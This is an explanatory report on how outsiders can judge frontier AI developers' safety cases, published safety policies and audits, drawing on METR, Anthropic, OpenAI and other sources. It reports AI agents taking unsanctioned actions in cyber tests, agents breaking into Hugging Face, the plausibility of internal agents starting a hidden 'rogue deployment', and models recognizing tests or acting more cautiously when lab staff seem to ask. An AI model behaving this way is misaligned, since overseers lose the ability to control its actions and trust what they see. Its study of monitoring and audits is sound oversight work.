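Outside criticism can improve a case before anyone relies on it. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's pilot report. After both sides revised their documents, METR listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. Anthropic said it largely agreed with METR's review and an internal team's review, though it did not endorse every concern. How much outsiders can achieve depends on their access and independence. QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case shows that appointing an advisor is not enough.

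*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends a more adversarial role for outsiders, who would red-team the case itself by looking for "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false or an argument might not hold. The idea comes from Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. In the pharmacy, one defeater would be that the monitor and the pharmacist may rely on the same record. Northmoor could refute it by showing that the two use separate records, or remove it by adding a second source for the patient's weight. If Northmoor could do neither, it should report a higher risk.

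Anthropic's August report lists its own doubts, including that models might be better at concealment than Anthropic believes or might recognize tests more often. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of his objections and then leaves its conclusions unchanged. The doubts did affect the overall rating, however. Anthropic's claims implied a "very low" risk of misalignment, but it chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown.

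Confidence in a safety case is hard to quantify. If a top claim needs ten independent subclaims to be true, and a developer is 95% confident in each, it should be about 60% confident that all ten are true. If the subclaims are related, the right figure could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how. Anthropic mostly grades its claims in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". This avoids false precision, but one reader may take "somewhat likely" to mean 55% and another 75%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* found no standard guidelines on how frontier developers should assess their confidence.

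The argument as a whole may also be wrong. Suppose a developer calculates a one-in-a-million yearly risk of disaster, but there is a 1% chance that its argument is seriously mistaken and the true risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and most of it comes from the possible mistake. Beyond a certain point, a developer gains more by having someone look for mistakes in its argument than by adding another safeguard to lower the calculated risk.

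Developers also have to revise a case when new evidence arrives. By April 2026 Anthropic had rated the risk from a newer model as very low but higher than for its predecessors, and in August it raised the rating to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, says Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous use, that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic's previous case had therefore described protection that was partly missing, and the company then revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks.

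Anthropic set July 15 as the cut-off date for the August report and published it about a month later. Between those dates, the AI Security Institute reported the incident in its own cyber testing. Mythos 5, one of the two models at the center of Anthropic's case, had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on October 23, ten weeks after the risk report. A fixed schedule will often produce gaps like this. A developer could also state in advance which events would reopen the case, such as an incident involving a covered model or the discovery that a monitor had been off.

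### Testing a case against what happens

A finished safety case, like any other document, is only weak evidence of control capacity. The work behind it can be much stronger evidence. To defend its pharmacy case, Northmoor would have to measure how often its monitor misses errors, test the monitor and the pharmacist together, and find out which records they use. An inspector could choose one of the resulting figures and ask Northmoor to reproduce it that afternoon. Northmoor could do so if it had done the work, but probably not if it had only bought the document.

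Observed rates should then replace the test rates in a case. The top claim is hard to check this way because wrong doses should rarely reach a patient, but the failures described in the subclaims are more common. In 1,000 difficult prescriptions, the agent should write about 100 wrong doses and the monitor should miss about 10 of them. If the pharmacist catches 40 that the monitor missed, at least one of Northmoor's figures is almost certainly wrong, and the hospital can find this out before any patient is hurt.

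This works only if the developer has made predictions that could turn out false. METR complained that the Opus 4.6 report contained relatively few of them, particularly about which long tasks the model could complete. If a developer predicts that its model will fail at a given task, or that its monitors will miss no more than a given share of planted violations, outsiders have a way to discover early that its case is wrong.

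## Do published safety policies predict what developers do?

In a frontier safety policy, a developer predicts what precautions it will take if a model turns out to have certain dangerous capabilities. Outsiders can later check whether it took them. A hospital that can't send inspectors to Northmoor might reasonably read the policy instead. How much it learns depends on whether developers keep such promises, and on how often they rewrite them before the promises fall due.

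### What the policies contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025. A typical policy sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. It specifies when the company will test for them, which safeguards it will add if a model reaches one, and who checks that it does so. Nine of the twelve had conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

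The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which METR's comparison quotes.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment |
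| Levels | One threshold for each risk, with two for weapons | "High" and "Critical" | "Critical Capability Levels" |
| What reaching one triggers | Stated company plans, and an argument about the risk in a public report | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Safeguards matched to the level |
| Promise to halt | Only in two scenarios that depend on competitors | No release, or no unsafeguarded development, until the risk is "sufficiently" reduced | Conditions for halting both release and development |
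| Who decides | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust must approve if the case leans on comparison with rivals | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Unclear who could halt a release without executives' consent |

A policy can't predict much about risks it leaves out. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, the risk that caused OpenAI the most trouble in 2026. Anthropic says, however, that it manages other risks outside the policy.

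Precise thresholds are easier to check, but the developer can still move them. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is fairly precise. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, the threshold is not crossed if the pace would have halved without AI tools and the tools kept it steady, even though AI would account for half of the progress. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace isn't that. This is sensible, but the change also makes the threshold harder to reach.

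The best-known policies may not be the ones a state can enforce. OpenAI designates a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its policy under California's SB 53 and its public summary for the EU Code. In it, OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, and leaves that judgment to a holistic review. Anthropic also handles SB 53 in separate documents. A customer who wants to know what a developer could be fined for should therefore read these separate documents.

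### How graders score them

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest attempt to grade developers. Its Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to June 3, 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each domain, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

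| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | C- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | D- |
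| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but the cutoff for a C+ appears to be 2.3, which OpenAI missed by 0.02.

Most of the index concerns what companies do and disclose. Only the four safety benchmarks directly measure how their systems behave. A fifth indicator, new in this edition, covers how companies handle harms that their systems caused or allegedly caused. The risk assessment domain counts tests that a company has run, which is better than counting promises, but reviewers learn about those tests mostly from the company's own reports. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators reward a company for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and a careful company could decline to do either.

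The index allows a crude check on whether companies with better safety policies also behave better. The letter grades for safety frameworks and for current harms, converted to numbers, have a correlation of about 0.7 across the nine companies. Without the top three companies, the correlation falls to about 0.1. Z.ai has no published framework but gets a better grade than Meta on current harms. Since the same seven people graded both domains, the 0.7 correlation may partly reflect their general impression of each company.

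Other graders look only at the text of the policies. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Almost no company quantified the risk it would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development. These scores are useful for spotting gaps in the policies, but a developer could raise its score by rewriting its policy without changing anything else it does.

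The institute's reviewers call stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", citing differences between what leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say in public and what their companies do.

### Promises kept, late and disputed

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including commitments on outside testing and the security of model weights. In 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On securing model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The scores were based on publicly disclosed behavior, so a zero means that a company had disclosed nothing, and it may have had good reasons to keep its security arrangements private.

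At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frontier safety policies, and four more joined later. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty had published one by December 2025. The promise is about the easiest in the field to keep, since it requires only a document. xAI met the original deadline of February 2025 with a draft, promised a final version within three months, and published it after about six.

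Safety reports on individual models have also come late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's first safety documentation some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians then accused the company of breaking the promises it made in Seoul. Google replied that it was honoring them and that the early release had been experimental. The dispute was partly about what counts as a release, which the promises had not defined.

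A similar ambiguity led to an accusation that OpenAI had breached SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model rated High for cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misaligned behavior that its policy seemed to require. OpenAI said it had complied because the policy required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. It called its own wording ambiguous. A regulator will struggle to prove a breach if the company and its critics can't agree on when a promise applies, and a customer could not have used this promise to predict how OpenAI would release the model.

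Developers keep some promises well. Anthropic (2026) lists the ways the company fell short of its first policy in the year after September 2023. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that none of this added much risk. It deserves credit for publishing the list, which outsiders could hardly have compiled. But it resolved two of the problems by relaxing the rules. The next version of the policy doubled the testing interval to six months and dropped the sixfold margin. Anthropic argued that rushing makes tests worse and that nobody could yet measure such a margin reliably. Both arguments may be right, but the company's later compliance will look better partly because the policy requires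 less.

Anthropic now also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method for finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical safeguards that would match everything found by outside participants in its bug bounty program. It had "moderate confidence" that it would do this by January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as complete on October 6, after a comparison with bounties run between April and September. A checkable promise should include a date, a benchmark and a stated level of confidence, as this goal did, although Anthropic assessed the result itself.

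OpenAI's policy faced a harder test in August 2026. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The policy requires safeguards during development for models at that level. OpenAI widened its monitoring and applied its strictest security requirements to Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused on August 18 because they did not yet meet those requirements, and that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. On September 1, *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

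So OpenAI wrote a threshold in advance and later took expensive precautions of the kind its policy called for. It is hard to say how much credit the policy deserves, because the break-in at Hugging Face had happened only weeks earlier and OpenAI cited both the threshold and the break-in as reasons. The policy also had not led OpenAI to monitor the evaluations from which the break-in came. OpenAI is now rewriting the policy, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

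The people who carry out a policy can change while the text stays the same. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. An outsider could not have told from the policy that summer whether the team had been disbanded.

### The retreat from pause pledges

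A promise to stop is the most valuable part of a safety policy and the hardest to keep. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, contained a strong one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment, regardless of what its competitors were doing, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

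Version 3.0, in force since February 24, 2026, replaced this pledge. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own. It promises to delay development or deployment as needed in only two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

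Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Outsiders would most want to know what Anthropic will do in that situation, and it is a likely one because the leading American companies are so close together. Under the policy, Anthropic would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. If it goes ahead on the grounds that its rivals are just as dangerous, it must publish its comparison with them and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

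OpenAI had moved in the same direction earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that under its April 2025 policy, the company would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Its earlier policy had ruled out releasing any model that still posed more than "medium risk" after safeguards. OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the danger had changed and would announce any such adjustment publicly. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers find that Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pledges.

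Anthropic argues that it faces a collective action problem: if one developer pauses while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Whether this is right depends on how the rivals respond. Suppose a careful developer adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe and three careless rivals add two points each, for a total of about seven. If the careful developer stops and the rivals don't change, the risk falls to six. If its customers and researchers move to the rivals, and each rival then adds 2.5 points, the risk rises to 7.5. Pausing increases the total risk if each rival's share grows by more than a third of a point. Nobody knows the real figures, and a pause might also lead rivals or governments to act in ways that reduce the risk. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not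 yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge in anticipation.

Amodei calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He does favor slowing down, preferably under laws that bind every developer.

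Critics mostly object to the broken promise rather than to the reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. Employees may have chosen Anthropic over other companies partly because of them. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. Because it could withdraw the commitments when they became hard to keep, they were never as reliable as those people thought.

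The smaller revisions also tend to come when a commitment is about to take effect. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, the company announced that it had applied the standard to Claude Opus 4. It explained that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main danger at that level. By July 2026 the policy was in its ninth version, the fifth in under five months. Some revisions made it stricter. The April 29 version, for example, let the trust order an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and veto the choice of reviewers.

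Yet the weaker text did not predict weaker conduct. In November 2026, nine months after giving up its unconditional pledge, Anthropic delayed its next big training run, although neither of the two situations described in its policy had publicly arisen. Someone relying on the 2026 policy would not have expected that delay, just as someone relying on the 2023 policy would not have expected Anthropic to weaken its promises later.

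### Do better grades go with fewer incidents?

The Future of Life Institute ranks Anthropic highest of four major developers, followed by OpenAI, Google and Meta, but the higher-ranked companies have more publicly documented cases of agent misbehavior. Most of the publicly documented cases in METR's list came from Anthropic, a few from OpenAI and none from Google or Meta. Anthropic may have more known cases because it publishes more, since the institute also gives it the highest grade for information sharing and Meta the lowest of the four.

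Differences in capability also make the comparison harder. The three companies with the best grades train some of the most capable models and run many agents, which gives them more opportunities for a serious accident and more reason to write a detailed policy. A company whose models can't break into computer systems will avoid break-ins even if its controls are poor.

Even with equal disclosure, there are too few companies to test whether grades predict incidents. Four developers can be ranked in 24 ways, so a ranking by grades would match a ranking by incidents perfectly about 4% of the time by chance. Anything less than a perfect match would fail the usual 5% significance test. Nine companies would be better, but those in the lower half of the index disclose so little that nobody could count their incidents.

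The index can be tested against one later event. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about a month after the index's evidence cutoff of June 3, 2026. The reviewers had placed OpenAI second overall and first for risk assessment, so the ranking did not predict the break-in. Their written advice would have been more useful to a hospital or insurer. They told OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before broad internal use rather than afterwards, and the break-in came from internal work on an unreleased model.

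Studying individual promises would avoid some of these difficulties, because nine companies have made hundreds of them. A researcher could record each promise's date and exact wording, then mark whether the developer kept it, broke it, or changed it before it was due. The last category matters most, because without it a developer that rewrote every inconvenient promise would have a perfect score. The researcher should also note what the developer gave up to keep each promise. A company that always publishes its reports on time has shown that it is organized, but this gives a regulator little evidence about whether it would halt a profitable model.

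## What can outside auditors establish?

A hospital that has read Northmoor's safety policy has only the company's word that anyone follows it. An audit could settle whether the company follows its policy, because an outside party would use non-public information to check the company's claims or practices against a standard. But people also use "audit" for much shallower checks, so if Northmoor announces that it has passed an audit, the hospital should ask what the auditor examined.

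### Testing, compliance and controls

Most outside evaluators test a model through an interface, much as a customer would use it, by sending it tasks and studying its answers. The results add to the developer's track record. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks, and that the developer may change the model while they are still testing it. The worst behavior they find is also only a lower bound on how badly the model can behave, because it might do something worse on a task they didn't try.

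A model may even behave differently depending on who is testing it. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The differences were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the person appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones do not.

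An auditor who checks compliance compares what a developer did with what it promised in its policy. If the promise is vague, the auditor has nothing definite to check. Brundage and colleagues think this is partly why outside assessors have mostly measured models and seldom confirmed developers' specific claims.

Auditors of internal controls try to find out whether the controls work, for instance by running a drill. Suppose three auditors visit Southwick. The first gives an agent 1,000 tasks and sees no violations. The second confirms that monitors cover a tenth of the agents' work, as Southwick's policy requires. The third plants a violation late on Sunday, and nobody stops the agent until Monday morning. All three write accurate reports, but only the third tells the hospital that its night shift is unstaffed.

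Developers tend to describe outside assessments more narrowly. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, presents them as a way to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement a developer's expertise. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) likewise treats them as additional evidence about models' capabilities and safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor who assesses one system correctly can still misjudge the overall risk. The auditor might test the public model while an internal one has much wider permissions. The developer might relax a filter the week after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A company may also protect its public product well but guard its model weights poorly.

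### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers judge how far they can rely on an audit. At higher levels, the auditor sees more, spends longer on the audit and takes less on trust.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What the auditor may conclude | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through an interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | The tests found no evidence of a given dangerous ability | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
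| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some view of the model's workings; samples of logs; unredacted safety cases; staff interviews | The developer's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules in the case examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, systems, decisions and relevant staff; continuous monitoring | The developer has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
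| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | The developer is complying, even if it had been determined to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, Southwick could show the auditor an organization chart that lists a night engineer, and the auditor would largely accept it as true. At AAL-2, the auditor would read the escalation logs and interview staff, and would probably notice that nobody answers alerts after midnight. But an AAL-2 auditor assumes the company is not actively lying. If Southwick forged the logs and coached its staff, discovering this might require an AAL-3 auditor, who can examine anything over several years.

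An AAL-2 auditor also has to assume that the sample represents the rest of the company. Suppose Southwick runs 100 internal AI systems, five of them without a monitor. An auditor who picks ten at random has about a 42% chance of including at least one of the five, but if Southwick picks the ten, it could leave out all five.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. They were unsure about the higher levels, but thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They intend AAL-4 for very demanding uses, such as checking that the United States and China are both keeping to an agreement on AI safety. Several of them work for organizations that assess AI developers, including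 METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in audits becoming more common. Still, in their table of what each level can miss, they give an unusually frank account of what those organizations can deliver.

### Four companies in one assessment

METR's Frontier Risk Report for February and March 2026 assessed companies rather than single models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as their own use of those models. The companies also answered METR's detailed questionnaire on capabilities, internal use and monitoring (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). METR combined the answers with its own tests of the models, staff interviews and an exercise inside Anthropic.

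METR found it plausible that agents working inside these companies were able and motivated to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that operates on its own without human knowledge or approval. METR did not say that they had started one. An evaluator could not have reached this conclusion by testing a released product, because it depends on unreleased models and on what each company lets them do. METR also found that developers vary in how thoroughly they track the use of their own computers, which is worrying because a developer that doesn't know what its computers are doing could easily overlook a rogue deployment.

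The companies could not approve or reject the report. But the published version lacks some supporting context, and METR did not mark every omission. The main conclusion also covers the four companies together, so it wouldn't help a hospital choose between them. Developers outside the group, such as xAI and the Chinese companies, could be better or worse.

### Evaluators inside the company

In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the systems that monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. This was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, meaning one where evaluators get employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents. METR called one of the vulnerabilities "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a remote tester would probably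 have missed it. Anthropic closed one gap in its monitoring within 24 hours of METR identifying it.

METR tested whether monitors covered the agents' work and whether they detected harmful behavior. In terms of assurance levels, METR had some of the access needed for a deep audit, but only enough time for a shallow one. The test is better evidence about control capacity than a policy or a questionnaire can provide, but it covers only part of what a customer would want to know. For example, METR's account does not mention assessing how staff responded when a monitor flagged something.

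Embedded assessments gained support after the break-in at Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in. On September 12 Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to host outside evaluators on an ongoing basis, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. How much outsiders learn will depend on the terms of their access, and Charnock and colleagues set out the main choices.

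They recommend that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work, including live systems, internal records and staff. The developer should grant further requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues add that if a developer refuses without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that access to people matters most. He thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

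Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be present continuously, because a developer's systems change between visits. A permanent team could also plant a violation at any time. Inspectors already make unannounced visits in food, drugs and nuclear safeguards. AI developers may not volunteer for such visits, because developers need time to arrange supervision and might have to interrupt large training runs.

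Public disclosure of an audit can range from nothing to a detailed report. If a developer announces only that a review took place, customers may be reassured even if the findings were terrible. An exit clause, which lets a developer withdraw before publication, would encourage developers to take part but distort what the public sees. Suppose evaluators complete ten assessments and four go badly. If three of those four developers withdraw, the public sees seven reports, only one of them bad, and the failure rate appears to be 14% instead of 40%.

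Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend detailed public reports that the developer can't block, at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not merely unfavorable findings, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Amodei has proposed similar limits, but critics doubt they will hold. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

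METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, gives both sides some support. Anthropic gave METR extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that the redactions mattered and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also published its disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold. So the redactions did not suppress unwelcome findings, but readers have to trust METR's judgment on evidence they can't see. A second auditor with the same access could check that judgment without making the evidence public.

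The remaining choice is what to do when an evaluator finds something serious. METR's report on the March exercise describes no formal escalation procedure. Anthropic responded quickly, but if it had refused to fix a problem, METR would have had no agreed way to escalate it. Charnock and colleagues want a named senior employee to be accountable for the response, and serious or unresolved concerns to go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Eventually, they want evaluators to be able to alert a government body if the company's own oversight fails, though they accept that this could discourage developers from volunteering for evaluation.

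### Trade secrets, scarce experts and speed

Developers have good reason to worry that embedded evaluators could learn secrets by overhearing conversations about unrelated projects, or from staff who say more than they would write down. Charnock and colleagues reply that on-site work can be safer than giving a remote evaluator deep access over the internet, where an attacker could steal the evaluator's credentials. The developer can provide the laptops, log what evaluators do, screen their notes and keep them away from unrelated work. It can also require a waiting period before they join a competitor. An evaluator under such rules may be less of a risk than an employee who can leave for a rival directly. These measures protect secrets during the assessment, but they don't make the evidence easier to publish afterward, as the November redactions show.

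Assessments can also create legal risk for developers. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and AI developers might fear similar orders. While assessments remain voluntary, a developer that invites evaluators in takes on a risk that more secretive competitors avoid. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on how to handle such demands, but they think developers will largely have to accept the risk, because an assessment that could never uncover anything embarrassing would be worthless.

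The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. A permanent team of ten at each of ten developers would take 100 of them. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, which would require even more people. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining specialists from several organizations, training academics and automating routine checks. They also point to consumer products, where demand for independent testing eventually produced enough laboratories. This suggests that demand could also produce enough AI auditors in the long run, but it won't add many by next year.

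Developers also change their systems so fast that an audit can be out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for settings that change daily. Each certificate would state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold. Under this scheme, an audit of who can stop a system should usually stay valid longer than a test of the model, since companies replace their models more often than they change who has that authority.

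### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An expert auditor with full access may still write a dishonest report. The best-known experiment on this took place in Gujarat, India, which requires many polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory traditionally chose and paid its own private auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

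Researchers working with the state's pollution regulator randomly put about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff did back-checks, returning to a random sample of the factories to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

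Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

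The old audits had been almost worthless to anyone relying on them. Of every 100 factories, 59 exceeded the particulate limit and auditors reported at most 7 of those, so at least 52 of the 93 factories that passed were over the limit. Learning that a factory had passed lowered the chance that it was over the limit from 59% to 56% at best. If false passes fell by 80%, to about 10, and every compliant factory passed, a factory that passed would have about a 20% chance of being over the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on better instruments.

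AI developers mostly choose their own outside assessors and pay some of them. METR relies on donations and, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, accepts no compensation for its assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. It therefore has no fee to lose by writing a harsh report, but it could lose access to the next model. The Illinois law forbids fees that depend on an auditor's findings but lets the developer choose the auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that such a ban is not enough, because an auditor may still hope for next year's contract.

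The small number of developers makes it even harder for auditors to stay independent. Financial auditors often treat a client that supplies more than 10 or 15% of their revenue as a threat to their independence. If an auditor worked only for frontier developers and earned the same amount from all five to ten of them, each would supply 10 to 20% of its revenue.

A regulator could copy much of the Gujarat design by collecting a levy from developers, assigning accredited auditors at random, and sending a second team to repeat a sample of the drills and tests. Ten AAL-2 audits a year would cost at least $10 million. Ten developers that each spent $1 billion a year on research, the threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, could raise this with a levy of about 0.1% of that spending. Random assignment would be harder, because only a few organizations have the right skills for some tests.

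Similar reforms might also work less well for AI than they did in Gujarat. The environmental auditors there measured quantities with legal limits, and a second team could easily repeat the measurements. Two competent AI auditors might honestly disagree about whether a monitoring system is good enough. The experiment also introduced several changes together, so a regulator that copied only the central payment might get much less of the benefit. Brundage and colleagues consider the evidence too limited to recommend a particular way of paying auditors, but they wanted progress toward alternatives by the end of 2026. Under the White House accord, developers will instead be hiring their own auditors that December.

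### Do developers act on what outsiders find?

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, is the largest attempt to answer this question. The researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 findings as adverse results that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own policies, and 179 of these met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

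The study establishes that developers responded to at least 14% of the significant findings, and that outsiders usually can't tell what happened to the other 86%. Developers didn't necessarily ignore those findings, because the researchers counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly connected it to the finding. A developer would count as unresponsive if it fixed a problem quietly or without crediting the evaluator, or if only the evaluator had reported the fix. Brundage and colleagues also cite cases in which British and American government testers found problems before a release and the developers then addressed them.

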